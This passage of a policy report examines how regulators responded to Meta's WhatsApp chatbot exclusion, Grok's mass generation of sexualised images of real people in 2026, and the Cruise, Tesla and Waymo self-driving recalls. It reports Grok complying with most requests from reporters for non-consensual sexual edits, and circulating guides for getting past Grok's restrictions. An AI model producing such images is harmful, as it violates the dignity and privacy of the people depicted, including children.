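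Meta's exemptions in Italy and Brazil are among the clearest cases of causation in this report, because each followed an order and applied only to that country's phone numbers. The evidence is somewhat weaker for the paid access of March 2026, which Meta offered under threat of an order. There is less evidence of what happened after the June order. When Steptoe published its analysis, it noted that nobody had publicly confirmed that Meta had complied.

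### An order to keep AI services available

In the privacy cases, regulators limited an AI service until the company fixed it. The three competition authorities instead acted to keep existing AI services available on WhatsApp when Meta wanted to remove them. None of the three asked whether the chatbots were accurate or safe, or whether they handled data properly.

An order to keep a service available needs closer supervision than an order to suspend one. In April 2023, anyone in Italy could see that ChatGPT was unavailable. Meta let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp but set a price that kept them away, so the Commission had to regulate the price as well. Ribera stressed that the order only required Meta to return to what it had done until January, which took no new engineering.

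Under the DMA, the Commission has no such earlier position to restore in Apple's case. Article 6(7) entitles rivals to the features that Apple's own services use, so Apple can comply either by launching Siri AI with equal access or by not launching it. If Apple doesn't launch it, European iPhone users have neither Siri AI nor a rival with the same capabilities. Under this article, the Commission can insist on equal treatment but cannot make Apple release a product.

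Meta challenged the Commission's order in the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta. A Commission decision stays in force during an appeal unless the court grants a separate request to suspend it. The court's president granted one in 2001, suspending interim measures that would have made IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, license its data structure to competitors. The court appears not to have ruled on Meta's appeal by early December 2026. If Meta wins, it could bring back the fee or the ban before the Commission has decided whether either was illegal.

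## Grok's sexualised images and the response in several countries, 2026

Grok's output came under scrutiny in January 2026, after X users had used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. X restricted Grok twice within a week, before any authority had finished an investigation. The restrictions reduced the number of such images appearing publicly on X, but Grok kept making them elsewhere. By early December, a Dutch court had ordered xAI to stop, the main European investigations were still undecided, and a new EU ban had just taken effect.

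### What Grok let users do

xAI launched the image-editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). X users could ask Grok in a short message to alter a photograph of a real person, and Grok's account posted the result publicly. Many asked it to remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Musk joined in at first, reposting images of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* describes.

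Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) instead links the surge to "spicy mode", a setting for sexual content in Grok's image and video generators. The December feature fits the timing better, because spicy mode had already existed for months. The law firm also says that Grok's image generator, unlike OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, appeared to have no safeguards against making intimate images.

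xAI also had few people working on the problem. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

### Estimates of scale

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, made the most detailed estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's feature produced on X between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about three million. CCDH estimated that 23,338 of these appeared to show children.

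The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the estimate of three million, which depends much more on how CCDH defined a sexualised image. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses, and did not examine the original photographs, the prompts or whether anyone had consented. Some of the images may therefore have shown adults who had asked for them. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it roughly a fifth too high or too low.

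The New York Times (2026) used a narrower count and found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 41% of Grok's image posts. Researchers cited by Bloomberg had earlier estimated up to 6,700 undressed images an hour. The three figures measure different things, but even the lowest would be far more than human moderators could review one by one.

### X's two restrictions

X's first response was a warning to users that left Grok's behaviour unchanged. In early January, its Safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

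On 8 and 9 January, X limited image generation and editing on the platform to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then use the feature, and X had payment details for those who could. But subscribers could still make the same images, and TechSpot pointed out that anyone could use the separate Grok app without paying. The app did not post its images publicly.

The second restriction came on 14 January, when X said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block applied to all users worldwide, including subscribers, according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*. X also announced a geoblock to stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where doing so was illegal.

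Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the image could remain available at its direct web address.

### The official acts and their timing

| Official act | Date in 2026 | Restrictions already in place | Position in early December 2026 |
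|---|---|---|---|
| India's notice to X | 2 January | None | X removed posts and accounts in January |
| Ofcom's first contact with X | 5 January | None | Led to a formal investigation |
| Indonesia's block | 10 January | Paying users only, on X | Lifted conditionally on 1 February |
| Malaysia's block | 11 January | Paying users only, on X | Lifted on 23 January |
| Ofcom's formal investigation | 12 January | Paying users only, on X | Open, with a narrower scope |
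| California's demand letter | 16 January | Both restrictions | No known outcome |
| European Commission's case | 26 January | Both restrictions | Undecided |
| UK data protection investigation | 3 February | Both restrictions | No known decision |
| Irish data protection inquiry | 17 February | Both restrictions | No known decision |
| Dutch court order | 26 March | Both restrictions | Unclear whether xAI has paid any penalty |

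India's technology ministry was the first to act, directing X to review Grok's technical safeguards and stop it from generating nudity and sexualised content. The ministry gave X 72 hours to report its actions and warned that X could lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. Indian officials later said that X had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts, but the deadline passed without any announced change to Grok.

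Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Buza and Deeg record that Indonesia's communications ministry suspended access and asked X to explain itself. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) includes a photograph, dated 12 January, of the restriction taking effect in Malaysia. Both blocks came after X had limited the feature to subscribers and a few days before the limit on edits. The subscriber limit evidently did not satisfy either government.

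Malaysia restored access to Grok after about 12 days, once its regulator said that X had introduced the safeguards it wanted. Indonesia restored access after about 22 days, once X had sent a letter describing its measures, but reserved the right to block Grok again if it found new violations. Neither government is known to have published a test of the safeguards, so the decisions to lift the blocks are weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

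California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January, the day of the second restriction. Two days later he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images and show within five days what it was doing. The letter relied on existing state law and was not a court order.

Other authorities acted in January. Buza and Deeg report that South Korea's media regulator ordered X to add age checks and content filters, Australia's eSafety Commissioner demanded information about safeguards, and three Brazilian bodies issued joint recommendations. The French government reported Grok's images for removal and referred the matter to the country's media regulator.

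### Britain's Online Safety Act

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content, to take proportionate steps to prevent that, and to remove such content quickly once they know about it. They must also update the risk assessment before significantly changing the service. Sharing an intimate image without consent is illegal in the UK whether or not AI made it.

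On 5 January, Ofcom (2026) gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting UK users. X answered in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation the next working day. When X announced the limit on edits, Ofcom welcomed it but kept the investigation open to find out what had gone wrong.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers Grok's images on X because users could share them with one another. It largely does not cover the same images if a person makes them alone in the separate Grok app. In an update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act regulates services where users share content, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that is none of these is outside the Act. The provider of a chatbot that can make pornography must check users' ages, but this only protects children from seeing the images and does not protect the person depicted. Ofcom therefore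 said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

If Ofcom finds a breach, it can require changes and fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site or make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from it. Ofcom has said it is unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

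In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok on Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices, according to the plan recorded by Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom has not published results showing how often Grok complied.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content and, for the time being, stopped examining X's duties to protect children from harmful content. It had found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography on X, which X fixed at once. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes the news as "new restrictions on the Grok AI chatbot", but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the access problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding against X, but it promised another update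 before the end of the year.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on X and other platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must identify and reduce the "systemic" risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content. They must also assess any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks before launching it. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

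The law therefore applies to X's decision to put Grok on a large platform and to the steps X took to control the consequences. It does not set a general standard for what an image model may produce. Three million sexualised images in eleven days are strong evidence that X either missed a risk or failed to control it, although a single illegal image would not by itself prove a breach.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January, 12 days after X's second restriction. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually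 explicit images*. The Commission could impose interim measures if X made no "meaningful adjustments", according to IT-Online, but had announced none by early December.

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the DSA mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that X should have assessed Grok, because its legal and technical links with X make it either part of the platform or a related system. X might respond that Grok is a separate product from another company. Vergnolle's argument is convincing for the public Grok account, which posted the images on X itself, but harder to apply to the standalone app.

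The case was still undecided on 3 December. Vergnolle calls it a critical test of the DSA, because child sexual abuse material is the most clearly illegal kind of content. The Commission took two years to fine X €120 million for transparency failures, in December 2025, so a slow decision on Grok would not be unusual.

### The data protection inquiries

Privacy law can apply to making an image as well as publishing it, because altering a photograph of an identifiable person means processing that person's data. The Irish DPC's February inquiry relies on this reasoning. The DPC is examining whether X had a lawful basis for the processing, built privacy protection into the feature and carried out an impact assessment. X's 2024 undertaking did not cover the images Grok made, because it concerned the data used to train Grok.

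Britain's ICO began investigating X and xAI on 3 February. Unlike Ofcom's case, its investigation covers how xAI developed Grok and whether the companies had safeguards against making harmful images from personal data. Both data protection cases began after X introduced its restrictions, so neither could have caused them.

### The Dutch injunction

Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies in Amsterdam without waiting for a regulator to act. A victims' fund supported the lawsuit. According to Offlimits, the claim was based on privacy law, the DSA, criminal law and the right to control one's own portrait. The court heard the case on 12 March in summary proceedings, an urgent procedure whose outcome resembles a preliminary injunction.

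xAI argued that it had already taken measures. But Offlimits produced a video of a nude person that it had made with Grok shortly before the hearing, and the court rejected xAI's defence, as Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images* reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*, the case turned on whether the companies had made it impossible to generate such content. This was a demanding test, and one working example was enough to fail it.

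The order of 26 March has three parts, which the European Audiovisual Observatory summarises:

- xAI may not generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit permission, or produce or distribute child sexual abuse material there.
- X may not offer Grok on its platform for as long as Grok can still be used to make such content.
- The companies must tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied.

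The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. PPC Land reports that the cap applies to each of the three companies separately. A company that ignored the order would reach its cap after 100 days and owe nothing more under this order for further delay. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026) reports that xAI's Dutch lawyer referred questions to the company.

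The Dutch court's order protected only people in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) says it applies in practice to the whole world because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. This reasoning is sound, since a user in Brazil could upload a picture of someone from Utrecht, and blocking Dutch users would not prevent that. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT raised the same difficulty. To comply fully with the Dutch order, xAI would have to change Grok everywhere or find a way to recognise Dutch residents.

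### Tests of the restrictions

Reuters carried out the most systematic public test. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, said that the person pictured had not consented, and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, as X was announcing the limit on edits, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January.

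The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but there were so few requests that chance could explain the difference. The reporters also chose their own requests, so neither percentage can be applied to ordinary use. They found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images. The failures were in the chatbot, where the results stayed private unless the user shared them. When Reuters sent xAI detailed questions, the company replied with its automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies".

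ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests from Reuters, so stronger safeguards were technically possible. But The Times reported in January that ChatGPT could also be used to undress women digitally, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes, realistic AI-made images of real people, on the Grok website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that they showed celebrities and an American politician, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) also reports the findings. xAI had not removed these images from its own site five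 months after the scandal, but some may have been older than the restrictions, so they do not prove that Grok was still making such images.

### Why X changed Grok, and whether the change held

The timing makes it unlikely that any one authority caused X's restrictions. X put the feature behind a paywall as Ofcom's deadline arrived. It limited edits on the day California opened an investigation, after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened a formal investigation. Newspapers were covering the images throughout, and the British government was considering a ban on X.

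The best evidence that the law mattered is X's promise of a geoblock for countries where such images were "illegal", which makes sense only as a response to legal risk. But the limit on edits applied worldwide, including in countries where no authority had acted. X may have wanted to end the bad publicity, or to avoid dealing with one regulator after another.

Publicity alone is a weaker explanation, because X had profited from attention before. Le Monde, cited by Vergnolle, reported that French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the controversy to raise the company's value. In the first days of January, X only threatened its users. The clearest difference the following week was that more authorities were demanding answers and two countries had cut off access.

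The effect of pressure from app stores is harder to judge. Three US senators asked Apple and Google on 9 January to remove X and Grok, but both apps stayed in the stores. The two companies may have pressed X privately, and a threat of removal would have been powerful. There is even less public evidence about pressure from advertisers. On balance, the threat of legal action, which publicity made urgent, best explains the January changes. In the terms used for the earlier cases, the changes fall between compliance with an order and a response to an informal request. India had directed X to change Grok's behaviour before either restriction, but X announced no change by the deadline, and the later limit on edits applied far beyond India. When the paywall appeared, Ofcom had only asked X for an explanation. It opened its formal investigation two days before the limit on edits.

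The restrictions worked better on Grok's public X account than in its private chatbot. The account stopped posting these images in large numbers, but the chatbot continued to make them at least until the Dutch hearing in March. Journalists and regulators could count the public posts, and British and EU platform laws applied most clearly to them. Comparing the two services cannot show whether publicity or legal risk had more effect, because both were greatest on X.

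Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents. The city of Baltimore sued xAI, X and SpaceX in March under consumer protection law and asked for changes to the product's design, according to Particle.news' *Dutch Court Orders Grok to Halt Nonconsensual Nude Images*.

### New bans on making the images

Britain first acted against users, making it a crime from 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. Parliament had already passed the offence, and the government brought it into force during the scandal. In February ministers also announced plans to apply the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots. Ashurst's *Data Bytes 64* (2026) explains that this would close the gap that had stopped Ofcom from investigating the Grok app. Ministers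 also proposed requiring platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. That rule was law by October, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), which notes that the EU still had no fixed deadline. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images.

The EU amended its AI Act to ban the tools themselves. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for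 small companies.

A general-purpose product such as Grok can fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to undress people. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the test, under which a provider breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them. This is less strict than the Dutch court's demand that generation be impossible, since a provider with good safeguards could still comply despite an occasional failure. But the ban applies directly to the model's behaviour, whether the images appear on a large platform or in a private chat.

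The ban also covers fewer kinds of image than people objected to. A picture that puts a clothed woman in a bikini may show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so many of CCDH's three million images could remain legal under this rule. X's own limit on edits is broader as written, because it mentions bikinis.

Enforcement had barely begun by early December. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), each member state must name an authority to enforce the ban, and 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for doing so. Kommersant's *Apple и Google обязали представить отчеты о борьбе с дипфейк-порно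 в ЕС* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple and Google what they do to protect users from sexualised deepfakes.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. The objection is fair for the images Grok posted on X, which the DSA already covered. It is weaker for the standalone app and for small nudification sites, which fall outside the DSA's strictest duties. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm to women in the European Parliament came from small sites, often based abroad. Fines will be hard to collect from those operators, whereas xAI has a publicly traded parent company with a large business in Europe.

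## Self-driving cars: the Cruise permit and Tesla's recalls

xAI could launch Grok's image editor without asking anyone's permission. A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs permits first, and the state can take them away. In October 2023 it suspended those of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, whose driverless taxis never returned to the state. Tesla needed no permit to sell cars with its driver-assistance software, but it has changed that software through safety recalls, which a federal agency can demand. The United States has no similar permit system for general-purpose AI models.

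### Permits before, recalls after

Two California agencies license robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless cars on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether those cars may carry passengers. A permit covers particular places and conditions, so a company must apply to the agencies again to expand. In November 2025 the DMV let Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, deploy in more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* then asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area.

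Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before they go on sale, but looks for defects afterwards. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. When a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

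### The collision of 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She suffered serious injuries.

Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw at that meeting ended when the car first stopped. It said it learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to show officials the full video but sometimes had internet trouble, and that they had not pointed out the dragging.

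A bad connection cannot explain why Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, or why the footage it showed to journalists stopped before the dragging.

### The suspension and the national halt

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, effective immediately. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds. Three concern danger to the public, and the fourth is that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about its technology. The broadcaster KQED reported that the DMV acted partly because Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision.

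The suspension had no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but it would get its permits back only after meeting the DMV's requirements. That August, the CPUC had allowed Cruise to expand its paid service in San Francisco over the city's objections. The San Francisco City Attorney welcomed the suspension and repeated the city's call for the CPUC to reverse its August decision (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

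Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars in every other city where they ran, including Phoenix, Houston and Austin. California had no authority in those cities, so this halt was the company's choice.

In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and updated their software so that they would stay still after a collision of this kind. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles without the update. The update addressed the fault in the cars but not the charge of misrepresentation.

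In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the CPUC and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA, and it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. All three penalties were for what Cruise had told officials or failed to tell them. They totaled about $2.1 million, a small amount compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the company.

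### Why General Motors stopped paying

General Motors announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and would move the technology into driver assistance for personal cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise had by then gone more than 13 months without a driverless service, although it had resumed supervised driving in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston.

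The suspension clearly caused the halt in California, but its role in the later closure is harder to judge. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. Those losses followed from both the suspension and the damage to Cruise's reputation, which happened together and had the same cause, but Cruise's costs were already high before either.

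Waymo needed permits from the same two agencies as Cruise, and it kept them and expanded while Alphabet continued to fund it. So California's permit system did not by itself make the business impossible. The suspension took away Cruise's main market when the company most needed to justify its spending, but General Motors could have funded a return and chose not to.

A service may not return even after the company regains its permit. The DMV had earlier suspended the permit of Pony.ai, a Chinese-American company, after one of its cars crashed. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, Pony.ai regained permission to drive with a safety driver but later moved its operations out of California.

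### How a recall by software works

A recall used to mean a trip to a workshop. Now a manufacturer can often send new software to the car over a wireless connection. The legal process is the same:

1. The manufacturer decides, by itself or under pressure from NHTSA, that its vehicles have a safety defect.
2. Within five working days it files a report giving the number of vehicles, the defect and the planned remedy.
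3. It provides the remedy free of charge and notifies the owners.
4. It reports to NHTSA every quarter on how many vehicles have received the remedy.
5. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy works, it can open a new investigation, called a recall query.

If a company refuses to issue a recall, NHTSA can hold a public meeting, order one and enforce the order in court. Companies rarely let a dispute get that far, so most recalls are officially voluntary. The word "recall" is misleading for software, because owners keep the car and can usually go on using the feature while they wait for the update.

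### Rolling stops and Full Self-Driving

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving needs a driver who watches the road and is ready to take over. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars with a test version of the software, which could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no other traffic nearby. This is illegal, though many human drivers do it. Tesla had deliberately programmed this behaviour, and disabled it after two meetings with NHTSA.

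The recall of February 2023, which NHTSA had asked for, was larger, covering 362,758 vehicles. The software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction with a stop sign without fully stopping, or cross on a steady yellow light without enough caution. It could also respond too little to changes in the speed limit. No single setting controlled all these behaviours, so Tesla had to improve the way the software handled junctions. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall, and it stopped giving the software to new users until the fix was ready.

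In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights. Tesla had rewritten much of the software since 2023, so the new reports do not prove that the old fix failed. But they suggest that a recall is less likely to fix a safety problem for good when the software keeps changing. In March 2026 NHTSA moved a separate investigation, into how the system handles poor visibility, to a stage that can precede a recall. That investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*.

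### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

Autopilot is an older and simpler Tesla system. Its cruise control keeps a distance from the car ahead, and its Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stopped emergency vehicles.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not involved. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver had cancelled Autosteer by accident. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The defect was that the system checked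 too weakly whether the driver was paying attention.

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began in October 2023. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) records that the company did not concur with the agency's analysis but agreed to a recall to resolve the investigation. The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles and came 28 months after the investigation began. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy and some doubts about them.

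| Problem | What the update changed | NHTSA's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that Autosteer is off | An optional setting makes an accidental turn of the wheel cancel cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already sold, and drivers can switch it off again |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | None specific to this part |
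| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later altered the sensitivity of the checks |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore the road | A one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on the cabin camera | None specific to this part |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y | None specific to this part |

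Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* explains that cars with a cabin camera and newer hardware were among the first to get the update. By the end of 2025, it had reached 2,007,492 vehicles, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is almost 99% of the recalled vehicles, a far higher share than recalls that require a workshop visit usually reach.

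### Whether the Autopilot remedy worked

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query into the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and worrying results from early tests. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in when the warnings started under the old and new software.

That test is strong evidence against the update in cars without a working camera, but it does not cover how the update performs when the camera can see the driver. The 20 crashes are also hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA asked Tesla for those mileages but appears not to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, almost three years after the recall.

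Tesla had also released updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, so if crashes fell afterwards, it would be difficult to tell which update had helped. NHTSA asked why those updates were not part of the recall.

NHTSA does not always insist on a recall. In April 2026, it closed an investigation into nearly 2.6 million Teslas with a feature for moving a parked car by phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes, all or mostly at low speed, and no injuries.

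### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo owns its driverless cars, so it can install fixes without waiting for customers. It had fixed all 3,067 vehicles in its December 2025 recall before it filed the paperwork.

The cars had been stopping for school buses and then moving off while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car could drive on to get out of a bus's way even though it wasn't blocking the bus. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October, 13 days after NHTSA opened an investigation, and installed it between 5 and 17 November. The timing suggests that the investigation may have hurried the company, but Waymo says its own engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in such events.

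Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed the recent software changes were enough.

Waymo's software fix may not have ended its cars' school bus violations. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents with school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) notes that most of the incidents the agency had counted came after the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which adds that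 the total count is hidden from the public. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months, so the rate of incidents could have fallen even though most came after the fix. The fix may also have removed one cause and left others.

### California's freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones led first to a recall and then to a permit restriction. In April 2026 its cars drove into closed construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars did so in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow down. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company began the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29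 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get past police officers who were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that Waymo stressed that the construction-site incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

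The DMV's order let Waymo keep operating on city streets, whereas Cruise had lost its whole driverless operation. But the order's effect again spread beyond the state. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market, although the order covered only California.

Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company had already sent out the hand-signal update, according to a report cited in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The freeway problem still had no final fix on 28 November, and the cars remained off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis,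 and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

### What made permits and recalls effective

When a company needs a permit before it can operate, the burden of proof is on the company. Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before its cars could return, and Waymo now has to do the same for freeways. In a federal recall, the company normally decides when its fix is ready, and NHTSA has to find evidence if it disagrees. This largely explains why California could stop a service within a day while the Autopilot recall took more than two years.

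Mandatory incident reports gave NHTSA evidence that it would otherwise have had to find in the press or in complaints. They also meant that companies could be punished for concealing information, as Cruise was. The public benefits less because companies can have details withheld. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questions how much anyone outside the agency can learn from the redacted records.

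Being able to point to a specific defect also helped regulators. Anyone can check whether a car rolls through a stop sign, and Tesla could remove that behaviour by disabling one function. It is much harder to tell whether a warning makes two million drivers pay enough attention, and NHTSA has been studying that question since 2024.

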